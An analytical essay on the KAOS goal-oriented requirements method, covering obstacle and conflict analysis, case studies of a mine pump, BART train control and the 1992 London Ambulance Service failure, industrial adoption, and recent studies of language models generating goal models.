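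Cailliau and van Lamsweerde applied the annotations to a model of the London ambulance service with 42 goals, 71 obstacles and 30 countermeasures. About 35 exceptions were attached to only seven goals, 15 of them to a single goal, and the original structure stayed almost unchanged. They judged the readability themselves. The annotations also hide combinations of exceptions without resolving them. For example, if the pump and the evacuation alarm both fail, someone still has to decide what should happen.

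### Switching countermeasures while the system runs

The experts' estimates can be wrong, or become wrong as conditions change. Cailliau's thesis therefore lets the running system measure its own obstacles. His example is a flood-warning system that measures a river's depth and speed and phones residents when the levels become critical. It can measure the speed with an ultrasound sensor or a camera. The system repeats four steps:

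1. Monitors count how often each leaf obstacle occurs.
2. A program recomputes the satisfaction rates of the high-level goals.
3. If a rate falls below the required one, the program selects a different set of countermeasures from those that the engineers prepared.
4. The system activates the new countermeasures and deactivates the old ones.

One obstacle is that the air stays dusty for two seconds, which means three dusty observations in a row at one observation per second. Each observation starts a new check, which stays undecided until the following observations settle it as true or false. The program estimates the obstacle's rate as the share of settled checks that were true. It calculates this share separately for each state in which a check began and uses the highest.

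In Cailliau's simulation, the ultrasound sensor began to fail more often at 08:26. The satisfaction rate of the goal of warning residents fell below the required level, so the system switched to the camera. It switched back at 09:21 because the camera's images had become too noisy. A two-second dip at 08:47 was too short to trigger a switch.

But reliable measurement takes time. Cailliau calculates that estimating an obstacle rate of 20% to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence, takes 6,146 observations, or about 1 hour and 42 minutes at one per second. By the same formula, five minutes of observations leave a margin of about 4.5 points. The real margins are probably wider, because the formula assumes independent observations and dusty seconds usually occur in succession. Engineers therefore have to choose between a system that reacts late and one that sometimes switches unnecessarily.

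The monitors cover only obstacles that the engineers have already identified and the system can observe. If no prepared selection reaches the required rate, the program picks the best one available. Cailliau suggests it could also ask a person for a new countermeasure.

### When a new goal clashes with an old one

A countermeasure adds a goal to the graph, and van Lamsweerde and Letier warn that it may interfere with goals already there. Such a clash is often a divergence, which arises only under some feasible condition. KAOS calls this the boundary condition. A condition B is a boundary condition for the goals G1, …, Gn if it meets three requirements:

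| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| The goals clash under B | {B, G1, …, Gn, Dom} ⊨ false |
| The clash needs every goal | For each i, B, Dom and the goals other than Gi ⊭ false |
| B can happen | Some behaviour of the agents produces B |

With only one goal, the top row requires that B and Dom entail ¬G, and the second row requires that B be consistent with Dom, which are the conditions for an obstacle. With several goals, analysts also exclude the trivial answer "at least one of the goals fails", because it contradicts the goals by definition without explaining anything.

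For an example, take another of Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's countermeasures to pump failure, an emergency pump. The mine already has a goal that forbids running a pump when there is methane. Suppose that goal applies to every pump:

```
New goal    HighWater ∧ PumpFailure ⇒ ○EmergencyPumpOn
Old goal    Methane ⇒ ○¬AnyPumpOn
Dom         EmergencyPumpOn ⇒ AnyPumpOn
```

Regression finds the boundary condition, much as it finds obstacles, except that it can now use the other goal as well as Dom:

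1. Negate the old goal, which gives ◊(Methane ∧ ○AnyPumpOn).
2. By Dom, it is enough that the emergency pump is on, which gives ◊(Methane ∧ ○EmergencyPumpOn).
3. By the new goal, high water and a failed main pump are enough for that, which gives

B = ◊(Methane ∧ HighWater ∧ PumpFailure)

If all three conditions hold at some tick, the new goal requires the emergency pump to be on at the next tick and the old goal forbids it. Either goal could be met without the other.

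Analysts can estimate the probability of B as they do for an obstacle. They should not multiply the satisfaction rates of the two goals, because Cailliau proves that conflicting goals are never independent.

The resolution strategies apply to divergences too. If preventing an explosion matters more than keeping the mine dry, the analyst can weaken the new goal:

HighWater ∧ PumpFailure ∧ ¬Methane ⇒ ○EmergencyPumpOn

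If the mine has gas, high water and a broken main pump, neither pump then protects it, and it may flood. The miners' safety depends entirely on the evacuation, so the analyst now has to look for obstacles to the alarm and to the way out.

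## What do the mine pump, BART and ambulance case studies show?

The mine pump, BART and ambulance case studies recur in the KAOS literature because researchers try out new techniques on the same few problems. The mine pump is a textbook exercise. BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail network, was still developing its new train control system when van Lamsweerde modelled it. The London ambulance service's system had already failed when researchers studied it.

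### The mine pump: a small problem with a known answer

Letier and van Lamsweerde call the mine pump a standard example, citing a 1983 publication and a 1990s textbook on real-time systems as its sources. Their version has only three agents: a high-water sensor, a low-water sensor and the pump controller.

Dubois, Yu and Petit (1998), in *From Early to Late Formal Requirements*, start from the miners instead, who can work safely only while water and methane are both below critical levels. With shortened names, their two top goals are:

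```
Avoid[WorkerInUnsafeMine]
    Inside(miner) ⇒ Methane < MethaneLimit ∧ Water < WorkLimit

Maintain[WaterLevelKeptBelowLimit]
    ❑(Water < PumpLimit)
```

Writing the goals down lets an analyst compare the two water limits. If WorkLimit is at least as high as PumpLimit, the pump goal already guarantees the water condition in the miners' goal, and the analyst could delete that condition.

But both goals are too ideal. Methane can rise too suddenly for the mine to be empty in time, so Dubois and colleagues give the miners five minutes to leave. Water can flood the mine within seconds, so they limit the pump goal to normal situations. The water condition is then no longer redundant, and if an analyst had deleted it earlier, the miners would have no obligation to leave a flooding mine.

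The weakened goal also has a gap, because it only requires each miner to be outside at some moment within five minutes. A miner who steps out and walks straight back in satisfies it.

The model also shows that the pumping and warning system cannot make the mine safe by itself. It warns the miners and depends on them to leave. Dubois and colleagues assume that miners always notice the alarm, and point out that the goals would need revising if they didn't. The system is guaranteed to monitor methane only while the mine is not flooded, so a flood could also stop the methane warning.

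Neither of these goals mentions the conflict between pumping and methane that later KAOS papers take from this problem. A solver has no basis for reporting a clash between the water goal and the methane goal until someone writes down that a running pump can ignite the gas, or the rule that follows from it.

With the rule in place, the problem is well suited to testing refinement and operationalization. A model with a water signal, a methane signal and a pump switch has eight states, so a person can work out by hand when the pump must run and when it may not. If a tool derives a wrong condition for the switch, the error is easy to see. Researchers can also compare a new technique with earlier ones on the same goals. *Building a bridge between goal-oriented requirements with KAOS and event-B system specifications* (Devroey, 2010) uses the mine pump to illustrate a translation that starts with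 one Event-B machine controlling all the data and splits it into a machine for each agent.

The same features limit what success on the mine pump can prove. The problem statement already names the dangers, the sensors and the pump, whereas an analyst of a real mine would have to discover them. A correct derivation is therefore good evidence that a technique's logic works, but only weak evidence that the technique would reveal something people had overlooked. The example also has only eight states, so it provides little evidence of how the technique would handle a large system.

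### BART: a model built from an independent document

For BART, van Lamsweerde used a case description from Sandia National Laboratories. He chose it because it was public and came from an independent source involved in the development, so nobody had written it to suit KAOS. It covers the part of the control system that sets train speed and acceleration.

He found the first goals by searching the document for phrases such as "purpose" and "in order to". At the top of the resulting graph, BART wants to serve more passengers, either by adding tracks or by running trains faster and closer together. It also wants safe transport, for which trains must respect the speed limit of each track segment, stay out of closed gates, and keep far enough apart. More capacity thus calls for shorter gaps between trains, while safety sets a minimum:

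Following(rear, front) ⇒ rear.Loc − front.Loc > rear.StoppingDistance

The stopping distance is the worst case at the rear train's current speed. The subtraction makes sense only if Loc decreases in the direction of travel, as the distance left to the terminus does. If Loc increased, the formula would require the rear train to be ahead of the train it follows. A proof that used the formula consistently would not expose this mistake, so someone has to check the formula against how the railway measures positions.

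Asking WHY trains must not enter a closed gate leads to the parent goal that no train is on a switch in the wrong position. A refinement pattern then supplies a missing subgoal: the gate is closed whenever the switch is in the wrong position. Without that subgoal, a train could obey every gate and still run onto a wrongly set switch. This is the study's clearest example of a goal not found in the first reading of the document.

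Asking HOW trains keep their distance leads down to single messages. In outline:

```
No train collisions
    Trains keep the worst-case stopping distance
        Safe speed and acceleration commanded
            Estimates of speed and position accurate   (tracking system)
            Safe command, given the estimates
                Command sent in time                   (control system)
                Command itself safe                    (control system)
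                Command delivered in time              (communications)
        Train responds safely to the command           (on-board controller)
        Train in front does not stop suddenly
```

The control system has only estimates of the trains' positions and speeds, so the tree includes a goal of keeping them accurate, assigned to the tracking system. A safe command keeps the acceleration below F, a function of the information about both trains. The paper does not specify F, which has to include the physics of braking. The published tree therefore shows how the agents' responsibilities fit together, but not that any particular acceleration is safe.

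The last line of the tree is the subgoal that the train in front does not stop suddenly. A derailment would violate this subgoal, yet BART's document gives derailment of the train in front as the reason for keeping the stopping distance. The refinement by itself therefore does not guarantee the goal in the case that motivated it. The analyst also needs to show that the rear train was far enough away up to the derailment and then brakes in time.

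The graph also makes alternatives easier to see. For example, each train could receive the speed and position of the train in front and calculate its own acceleration, making the system fully distributed. This would remove the risk of late commands from a central computer, but information about the train in front could still arrive late.

Other obstacles include a corrupted command and a command sent to the wrong train. To handle outdated information about a train, van Lamsweerde proposes full braking once the message's time stamp has expired.

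He also analyses a conflict over the speed that the system commands. Unless a train has been ordered to slow down, a smooth ride requires the commanded speed to be more than 7 mph above the actual speed. For safety, it can be at most f above the actual speed, where f depends on the distance to whatever is ahead. If a train is travelling at 30 mph and f is 5 mph, the safe limit is 35 mph, but a smooth ride requires a commanded speed above 37 mph. The two goals conflict whenever f is 7 mph or less, and van Lamsweerde resolves this by suspending the smooth-ride goal in those cases.

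The document already contained hints of this conflict, along with suggestions for assigning goals to agents and for a separate station computer that could take over responsibility for safe accelerations. The study is therefore good evidence that a goal model can organise a real document and turn a vague conflict into an exact condition. It is weaker evidence that a goal model can lead to new findings, because the paper does not report that BART's engineers learned anything from the model or changed the design.

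### How London's dispatch system failed

In 1992 the London Ambulance Service received between 2,000 and 2,500 calls a day. Staff wrote the details of each call on a paper form, a conveyor belt carried the forms across the control room, and allocators for three divisions of the city chose the ambulances. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes how the service tried to replace this process with a computer system in a single step. From 26 October the service relied only on the computer's allocations, in a rearranged control room with no paper backup. The software was incomplete, and nobody had tested it fully.

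The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss* describes two chaotic days in which calls went missing, some incidents got several ambulances, and some callers waited hours for one. The inquiry noted that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a patient's death.

According to the inquiry, the computer overall did what its designers had intended on those two days and did not fail in a technical sense. But the design required almost perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. As the information got worse, staff had to deal with more exception messages. Ambulances came late, and people still waiting called again. The number of emergencies was not exceptional, and most of the increase in calls came from these repeat calls and unidentified duplicates.

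The failure of 4 November had a different cause, a minor programming error that crashed the system. The backup, which the service had not tested adequately, did not take over. The Health Secretary told Parliament that the inquiry had found failures on all sides (Hansard, 1993).

### A goal graph made from the inquiry report

Van Lamsweerde and Letier reverse-engineered a goal graph for the system from the inquiry report. They began with the common-sense goal that every incident is resolved, added goals that the report stated or implied, and used refinement patterns to find missing ones. The upper part looks like this:

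```
Incident resolved
    Incident reported
    Ambulance intervenes
        Ambulance mobilized
            Incident filed
            Ambulance allocated
            Allocated ambulance mobilized
        Mobilized ambulance reaches the scene
    Intervention resolves the incident
```

In the goal graph, the allocation goal has a subgoal of accurate information about where ambulances are and whether they are available. This information depends on the crews, their data terminals, the radio network and the dispatching software. The inquiry concluded that the developers had probably not appreciated how much depended on such information. A goal graph makes the dependence hard to overlook because every part of it needs a responsible agent.

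One of the leaf goals is that a mobilized ambulance at most 11 minutes from an incident arrives within 11 minutes. The non-persistence pattern suggested two conditions that have to last until the ambulance arrives: it stays mobilized for that incident, and it keeps getting closer. Their failures form the two main branches of the obstacle tree:

```
Mobilized ambulance not at the scene in time
    Mobilization retracted
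        Destination changed
            Crew confuses the location
        Destination forgotten
        Mobilization cancelled
    Ambulance stopped or going the wrong way
        Stopped
            Breakdown or accident
            Stopped in traffic
        Going the wrong way
            Lost
                Crew in unfamiliar territory
            Traffic diversion
```

The tree is a useful checklist, but part of its derivation relies on a false domain property. Van Lamsweerde and Letier assume that an ambulance that arrives in time gets closer at every time step. But an ambulance that starts 6 minutes away and waits a minute at a red light still arrives after 7 minutes, well within the limit. Stopping in traffic is not an obstacle in the strict sense, because it doesn't entail that the goal fails. The correct obstacle is a stop that uses up the ambulance's spare time.

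A second tree concerns the order that the computer prints at an ambulance station:

```
Mobilization order not taken by the ambulance
    Order intended for an unavailable ambulance
    Order ignored
    Order taken by another ambulance
```

Suppose the order names ambulance A but the crew takes B. The patient still gets an ambulance, but unless someone corrects the records, the computer lists A as dispatched and B as free. It may then send its next order to B, which is already on the road, while A stands idle. The same obstacle therefore also defeats the goal of accurate availability information. Van Lamsweerde and Letier attribute many of the reported failures to the way the system dealt with this obstacle.

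### How well do the obstacles match what happened?

Two tables in the paper compare obstacles to the mobilization goals with the events of October and November 1992. They have about 35 entries, and seven different obstacles match something that happened:

| Derived obstacle | Event in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Software does not send the order | No telephone line was free |
| Order does not reach the station | Radio congestion and blackspots |
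| Another ambulance takes the order | Crews took a different vehicle from the allocated one |
| Crew forgets to acknowledge the order | Crews did not press the status buttons |
| Crew presses the wrong button | Crews pressed buttons in the wrong order |
| Acknowledgement does not arrive | Communication bottleneck and radio blackspots |
| Software ignores the acknowledgement | The system failed to catch all the data |

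Van Lamsweerde and Letier conclude that their obstacles cover the various problems that occurred, as well as many that could have occurred but didn't.

Coverage of this kind is easy to achieve, however, because if the refinements are correct and Dom is true, a list with the negation of every leaf goal covers every possible failure. "Software does not send the order" covers a busy telephone line, but it would also have covered a fire in the computer room. The obstacle that crews take a different vehicle is better evidence, because it is specific enough that an engineer knows what to design for.

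Hindsight weakens even this evidence. Van Lamsweerde and Letier knew how the system had failed when they looked for obstacles, and they drew both their goal graph and the events they compared it with from the inquiry report. They invented the method, applied it and judged the matches themselves. No control group analysed the same system without KAOS, so we can't tell whether an experienced team with an ordinary checklist would have done as well. They also had no way to test whether the unmatched entries were valuable warnings or false alarms.

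Van Lamsweerde and Letier report a somewhat better comparison for the meeting scheduler, because the earlier list of obstacles came from someone else. Colin Potts had identified 17 obstacles informally, and the formal techniques generated all 17 and a dozen more. However, van Lamsweerde and Letier knew his list too.

Some of the London ambulance failures fit poorly into an obstacle tree. Late ambulances led to repeat calls, which increased the control room's load and delayed ambulances further. An obstacle tree can list each of these causes, but it has no cycles, so it cannot show how they reinforced one another. Van Lamsweerde and Letier acknowledge that combinations of obstacles made the London failures worse, and recommend resolutions that address such combinations.

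A longer list of obstacles might also have made no difference. Most of the potential suppliers who met the project team raised concerns about the timetable, and the team told them it was not negotiable. The inquiry concluded that management had ignored or rejected advice from many sources about the risks. Van Lamsweerde and Letier are rightly cautious about what their method would have achieved, writing that resolving the obstacles would "hopefully" have prevented such scenarios.

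### Allocating ambulances by division

One obstacle is that ambulance crews get lost in unfamiliar territory. Van Lamsweerde and Letier propose to make this rarer by splitting London into divisions and sending ambulances only to incidents in their own division. This resolution replaces the goal of allocating an ambulance from anywhere in London with the goal of allocating one from the right division.

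The old paper-based system had worked this way. The system that failed abandoned the policy, and its redesigned successor restored it. This history suggests that the resolution was practical, but also means that the analysts didn't have to invent it.

Divisions can delay responses near their boundaries, a problem the graph helps to identify. Suppose an incident happens near a boundary, with one free ambulance 4 minutes away on the other side and another 9 minutes away in the same division. Under the policy, the service sends the ambulance that is 9 minutes away, which violates the goal of allocating the nearest available ambulance. The service has to decide whether better local knowledge justifies these delays, or whether to allow exceptions near boundaries.

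The options for handling orders taken by the wrong ambulance also differ in how much they require of crews. The crew could report the switch by radio, a device at the station could stop an ambulance from leaving without an order, or the order could let the crew choose the vehicle. The last option fits the inquiry's finding that many staff experienced the system as a "strait jacket" and tried to keep some local flexibility.

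### When to stop refining

Based on the London study, van Lamsweerde and Letier suggest that analysts can stop extending an obstacle tree once they have an adequate resolution and the remaining risk is acceptable compared with the cost of resolving it. Analysts can also stop looking for alternative obstacles once the set they have is domain-complete.

The search for obstacles can sometimes stop at the negated goal. Van Lamsweerde and Letier stopped there for the goal that the automatic location system reports ambulance positions accurately. They didn't know enough about the device to go further, and they argue that engineers can plan for wrong positions without knowing what causes them.

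If the model treats the location system as several smaller agents, analysts can derive more specific obstacles, but they have more goals to refine and assign. Van Lamsweerde and Letier also note that knowing the causes of an obstacle may lead to better resolutions. This seems especially important when a countermeasure could fail for the same reason as the original device. For example, if radio blackspots make the recorded positions wrong, asking crews to radio in their positions will not help in the places where the records are worst.

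## Does the method work outside its authors' examples?

Researchers built the models of the mine pump, BART and the London ambulance service from published documents. Consultants have also used KAOS for paying customers, mostly without its formal part.

### The Louvain projects

By 2004, CEDITI, a spin-off of the university in Louvain, had applied KAOS in about 20 industrial projects. Van Lamsweerde's 2004 keynote, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering: A Roundtrip from Research to Practice*, lists applications including phone service over television cables, test suites for rocket launches, production scheduling for car makers, drug dispatching, a newspaper's back office and a hospital emergency service. Two air traffic control projects were only preliminary studies. In 2008 van Lamsweerde put the total number of projects at about 25.

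He gives the size of seven of the models:

| | Smallest | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 56 | 171 | 640 |
| Requirements | 50 | 164 | 440 |
| Agents | 8 | 32 | 315 |
| Operations (five models) | 36 | 59 | 86 |

Even the smallest of these models has more than the 42 goals in the London ambulance model that Cailliau and van Lamsweerde annotated with exceptions, so the notation can be used for more than textbook problems.

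A medium-sized project took 3 to 8 person-months. Modelling took a third of the effort, or roughly one to three person-months. Interviewing, transcribing and studying other sources took 43%, and the consultants would have needed much of that time with any method.

Most of the projects involved no formal analysis. The analysts used the refinement patterns informally, as prompts, and van Lamsweerde reports that this helped them notice missing goals and overlooked alternatives. In 2008 he added that this informal use had worked "surprisingly well" even for analysts who knew no temporal logic. The tools that check refinements with a solver were still research prototypes then. The industrial projects therefore provide evidence mainly about informal goal modelling, and little about whether the proofs are worth the effort.

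The evidence of success is that customers in most projects told the consultants the requirements document was far better than any they had seen before. But they were comparing it with documents for other systems, and van Lamsweerde himself lists, among the obstacles to adoption, that customers can infer little about the quality of the finished software from good requirements.

### Objectiver and the Huawei deployment

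The group's research prototype, GRAIL, was not ready for projects of this size, so developers reworked it into a commercial tool called Objectiver. Analysts use it to draw the models, search them for gaps, and generate a requirements document whose sections follow the goal graph. Darimont's slides, *OWEB*, describe the desktop version as essentially a tool for one user on one machine, and present a web edition for teams. Darimont runs Respect-IT, which sells both versions.

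Respect-IT is very small. Companyweb's *Information about Respect-It* lists the company as active, with one full-time employee and a gross margin of about €16,000 in its 2023 accounts. A railway that wants to maintain a goal model for thirty years would have to consider that.

The web edition grew out of work for Huawei, which began looking at KAOS in 2013. Ponsard and Darimont (2017) explain in *Improving Requirements Engineering through Goal-oriented Models and Tools* that the company found the full method too complex and kept only goals and responsibilities. It already had its own way of modelling the domain, and it replaced the operation model with test scenarios in structured English.

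In one example, the goal is for a car park to report the status of each zone to drivers inside. In the two scenarios that illustrate it, a car enters or leaves a monitored zone, and the display shows either the number of free spaces or that the zone is full. Like KAOS operations, such scenarios have a precondition, a trigger and a postcondition, and testers can run them automatically. But examples don't entail a goal. These two don't specify what the display should show when the counter fails, and no completeness check would detect the omission.

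At the time, fewer than 30 of Huawei's more than 170,000 employees actively used the tool. Ponsard and Darimont had seen only a few pilot projects and wrote that they could not yet quantify any gain in quality or productivity. In the *OWEB* slides, Darimont writes that one of the world's largest telecoms companies has already used the tool successfully, but he gives no figures.

Objectiver was still used for research in 2023, when Ponsard and Darimont published *Towards Multi-Level Structuring of Goal-Oriented Models for Improved Model-Based Systems Engineering*. They show a large model, with 225 goals, 45 diagrams and more than ten levels of refinement, and argue that its structure does not make clear which goals belong to which subsystem. The paper proposes letting analysts allocate a goal to a whole subsystem before refining it further. Ponsard and Darimont tried this on the meeting scheduler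 and planned to test it on a railway system.

### What outsiders found

In *Does Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering Achieve Its Goal?* (2017), Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues compared the research with industrial practice by classifying 246 highly cited papers and sending a questionnaire to 46 practitioners in their own networks. The website Chuniversiteit summarises the results under the same title.

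Of the 246 papers, 86% had no author from industry or an applied research institute. Case studies appeared in 120 of the papers, and about 100 of those studies took place in artificial conditions. About three quarters tested whether a new approach was feasible, and the rest examined how useful an existing one was. In most of the studies, the researchers did not ask practitioners for feedback.

The papers came from a survey of the field by Horkoff, Aydemir and colleagues, later extended as *Goal-oriented requirements engineering: an extended systematic mapping study* (2019). They included only papers with at least three citations and left out theses and workshop papers. They found many new proposals that few people cited, and a slight rise in case studies and in papers that built on earlier work. Selecting papers by citations suits a study of research, but it can easily miss industrial use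 because consultancies have little reason to publish. For example, CEDITI's 20 or so projects take up about a page of van Lamsweerde's keynote.

The questionnaire is small but gives more direct evidence about practice. The practitioners saw value in goals but disagreed about what a goal is. Those who had used formal approaches appreciated them but worried about overhead and scale. Others saw no need for them or found them too hard to adopt. Few respondents used any of these methods, even though they knew requirements researchers personally and had probably heard more about the methods than most of their colleagues.

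This fits what is known about ordinary practice. *Status Quo in Requirements Engineering* (2018), which compares organisations in different countries, found that they often document requirements as text and mostly gather them through interviews, facilitated meetings and prototypes.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering Method*, by Al-Subaie and Maibaum, describes the most detailed outside test of KAOS itself. A single novice user spent 24 weeks full time applying KAOS and its tool, Objectiver, to postgraduate admissions at King's College London while evaluating both. The method was good at exposing irrelevant requirements, reducing ambiguity and linking requirements to goals, but bad at linking requirements to their sources, such as an interview, and at reusing parts of earlier models. Objectiver could hang when the user imported a large fragment.

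These are the judgements of one beginner. Al-Subaie and Maibaum planned to discount any problem that did not recur in a second project, but published these results before finishing it. Some of the faults concern the tool rather than the method. Van Lamsweerde's keynote describes links from interview transcripts to model elements, and the Huawei version let analysts tag goals in a Word document.

Controlled experiments have larger samples but address a narrower question. In *A controlled experiment to evaluate the understandability of KAOS and i**, two groups of bachelor students analysed models of a mobile robot, and i* was easier to understand than KAOS. An earlier experiment, *Comparing Goal Modelling Languages* (2007), found that the quality of the models depended heavily on how well the language's features suited the context. Neither result shows whether KAOS serves its main purpose,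 because a student may understand an i* diagram faster and still be unable to tell whether its subgoals suffice.

Experience reduces the difficulty of understanding goal concepts but does not eliminate it. Engelsman and Wieringa (2014), in *Understandability of Goal Concepts by Requirements Engineering Experts*, tested ARMOR, a language that borrows goal concepts from KAOS and other methods. Requirements experts made fewer mistakes than the enterprise architects in an earlier experiment, but of similar types.

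The experiments that come closest to testing the claims made for refinement used a different framework, Desiree. *Engineering Requirements with Desiree* (2016) reports three experiments in which students analysed requirements with either textbook techniques or Desiree's refinement operators. The operators helped when students had enough training. This makes it more plausible that systematic refinement is useful, but Desiree's operators are not KAOS patterns, and a company would have to pay for the training.

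### The cost of formalization

Critics object that few projects have the resources to write goals in temporal logic and prove refinements. Van Lamsweerde replies that analysts can use patterns instead of doing the proofs themselves, and that only critical goals need formulas.

Experience supports part of this reply. Analysts at CEDITI completed projects in a few months and found the patterns useful without writing any logic. The claim that formal treatment is worth the effort for the critical goals rests on argument, because the published effort figures don't separate out the effort spent on formal work or the errors it caught.

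Patterns also leave the analyst to write the right formula, which is hard even for specialists. A slide by Darimont, who developed the refinement patterns with van Lamsweerde, gives the rule that when a train longer than the platform has stopped in a station, the doors beyond the end of the platform stay closed. The formula below it has the implication the wrong way round. It requires that, if any door is open, every closed door is beyond the end of the platform. If all the doors are open, there are no closed doors, so the formula holds even though passengers at the back can step out onto the track. A proof that used this formula would not rule that out.

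In 2008 van Lamsweerde explained the slow adoption by comparing practitioners to smokers, who know that their habit is unhealthy but carry on. The comparison is weak because the method's benefits are not as well established as the harm from smoking. He gave a more convincing explanation in 2004, that the benefits are hard to measure and that a company has to pay for them before it knows whether the project will succeed.

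### Incomplete domain knowledge

Another objection is that a proof of completeness means little when nobody knows everything about the domain. The standard reply is that completeness in KAOS is only relative to the known goals, expectations and domain properties. This is correct by definition, but it doesn't help anyone find the missing facts.

In the admissions project, the head of department had delegated all the relevant duties, to the PhD tutor among others, and so did not appear in the model. Every goal could have a responsible agent even though the model omitted the person who answers for the tutor's decisions. Al-Subaie and Maibaum conclude that KAOS does not deal with delegation and offers little help with requirements that are missing from the model.

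Obstacle analysis is the part of KAOS meant to reveal such gaps. An analyst who considers what happens when the tutor is ill will probably think of the head of department. Van Lamsweerde reports that asking what could go wrong uncovered missing requirements in many projects. This is evidence, but he gives no counts and doesn't compare the results with what the same analysts would have found using a checklist.

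### Vague and disputed goals

Real organisations often have goals that are vague or that their members disagree about. In KAOS, analysts treat vague goals as soft goals and check the precise ones for conflicts.

Al-Subaie and Maibaum complain that soft goals fall outside the satisfaction argument, so an analyst can prove that an admissions system meets its deadlines, but not that it treats applicants well. They also found that temporal logic could not be applied to top-level goals, and that the completeness check was useful only once goals were fairly specific.

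Conflict analysis helps once people have stated what they want. Suppose the college wants every applicant to have a decision within four weeks, but wants no one rejected until every possible supervisor has replied. The boundary condition, under which these goals conflict, is that after four weeks an applicant has no offer and some supervisor has not replied. The college still has to decide which goal to relax.

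There is some evidence that goal models help people make such decisions. In the CEDITI projects, decision-makers studied the alternative refinements and assignments closely and cared little about the class diagrams. This evidence is the consultants' own observation, and it concerns choices between options more than disputes between people. Van Lamsweerde also conceded, in 2004 and 2008, that the method lacked a simple and precise way to handle goals that hold only in some percentage of cases. Later work on satisfaction rates addresses this, if someone can supply the estimates.

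### Working from the top down

The last common objection is that people discover requirements by describing incidents, complaining about the present system and reacting to prototypes, rather than by starting from a broad purpose and dividing it up. Van Lamsweerde answers that analysts normally work in both directions, asking WHY about a scenario as often as they ask HOW about a goal.

This reply has the best support of the four, because the projects started that way. CEDITI's consultants worked from interviews and existing documents, and sometimes had to rework requirements documents that nobody could understand. Delandtsheer and Ponsard (2009), in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering in Action in the Transportation Sector*, also started from requirements written as text. At Huawei, the business department collects what customers want as short "user stories" that each end with the customer's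 goal, so the analyst already has an answer to the first WHY.

The objection still partly holds for beginners. The novice at King's College got no help from KAOS until there were some initial goals, and too little when a poor early choice meant rebuilding much of the model. With the second project still unfinished, Al-Subaie and Maibaum softened the first complaint, because an experienced user would probably learn to gather information in a form that suits the method. Van Lamsweerde agrees that unskilled analysts need more guidance in both directions.

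## Can language models write goal models and check them?

Much of the effort in a KAOS project goes into reading interviews, drawing the goal graph and writing formulas for critical goals. Language models can now do part of this work. In this use, they help an analyst describe a system that people are designing and do not plan actions of their own.

### From interview transcripts to a goal graph

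In *Generative Goal Modeling*, Sharfuddin and Breaux (2025) used 34 interviews in which one student asked another about a web application, such as an email client or a travel planner. The interviewers also listed the goals they heard, so the researchers could compare these lists with the goals the language model GPT-4o found.

GPT-4o receives four speaker turns at a time, and each set overlaps the previous one by two turns. When it received a whole transcript at once, it found the fewest goals in the last tenth. Each run misses some goals, so the researchers repeat the extraction ten times. A clustering program then groups goals with similar wording and keeps one from each group at random. This removes duplicates but can also remove distinct goals. One group contained both "Push code to version control" and "Edit text-based files", so at least one of them was dropped.

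GPT-4o then receives the remaining goals as lines of Python. It adds two or three broader goals that nobody mentioned and writes code that links the goals into a graph. A computer can reject the result if the code doesn't compile or the graph contains a cycle.

GPT-4o and the interviewers both found 173 goals. The interviewers found another 76, and GPT-4o found another 30. The paper reports that GPT-4o matched 62.0% of the interviewers' goals, but that figure is the shared goals as a percentage of all 279 goals found by either. GPT-4o matched 69% of the interviewers' 249 goals. The transcripts supported all but two of GPT-4o's goals, which the paper reports as 98.7% accuracy. One of the two was "Save and read posts when offline". GPT-4o had turned an obstacle into a goal here, since the interviewee had complained that being offline prevented this.

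The links were less reliable. The researchers judged 550 pairs of goals from 15 transcripts and agreed with GPT-4o on 72.2% of them. Answering "yes" for every pair would have scored 56%. GPT-4o had linked 300 of the pairs, 227 of them correctly, and had missed a link in 80 of the other 250. The two researchers found the task hard too. Their agreement on the first 50 pairs was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.71 after they wrote four rules.

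Those rules count one goal as a refinement of another if, for example, it describes the same activity more narrowly or is a step in it. "Receive frequent notifications about rain in real time" therefore refines "Provide timely and accurate weather information". But an app could send frequent notifications that are all wrong, so the first goal does not entail the second. The study also leaves out AND-refinements. Its 72.2% measures whether goals are related, and a KAOS analyst would still have to check whether the subgoals are sufficient to achieve the parent goal.

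### Several models that negotiate

Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *QUARE*, start from a short project description instead of interviews. They give five copies of gpt-4o-mini different roles: safety, efficiency, sustainability, security and privacy, and ethical responsibility. The pipeline has four main steps:

1. Each copy writes requirements from the viewpoint of its role.
2. A program picks out pairs with very similar wording, and a model decides whether they are duplicates or conflict. The copies then debate each conflict for up to three rounds.
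3. The program merges duplicates and arranges the requirements in a KAOS graph with three levels.
4. Further checks examine the graph and compare it with industry standards.

In one example, the safety role allows a self-driving car 500 milliseconds to combine and verify its sensor data, while the efficiency role requires a result within 30 milliseconds. The compromise is a fast path that takes at most 30 milliseconds in at least 99% of cases, with a slower verification that runs in parallel when something looks abnormal. The car keeps planning with the fast result while the verification runs.

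This is a sensible design, but it weakens the original safety proposal because the car may act on data it has not fully verified. The filter for similar wording could also miss the conflict between the mine's goals about high water and methane, because those goals share few words.

Cheng and colleagues compared QUARE with a single model and with their own reconstructions of two earlier systems, MARE and iReDev, on five small projects:

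| | Single model | MARE | iReDev | QUARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements per project | 14.2 | 24.4 | 28.1 | 35.0 |
| Clauses of standards covered | not reported | 47.6% | 47.8% | 98.2% |
| Detected conflicts resolved | not reported | 66.7% | 46.7% | 25.0% |

QUARE's resolution rate is low partly because it detects more conflicts than MARE. For every 100 conflicts MARE detects, it resolves about 67, while QUARE detects about 320 and resolves about 80. QUARE passes the other 240 to a merging step that uses priority weights.

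The coverage figure needs more caution. A language model judges whether the requirements satisfy each clause, and partial satisfaction counts. Cheng and colleagues attribute QUARE's lead to the final checks, but also report that these checks don't change the requirements. In a blind review of 74 requirements, people rated QUARE's only slightly easier to verify than those of the other two systems, with a score of 4.27 out of 5 against 4.00 and 4.05. The model that acted as judge gave QUARE 4.97 and each of the other two 3.95.

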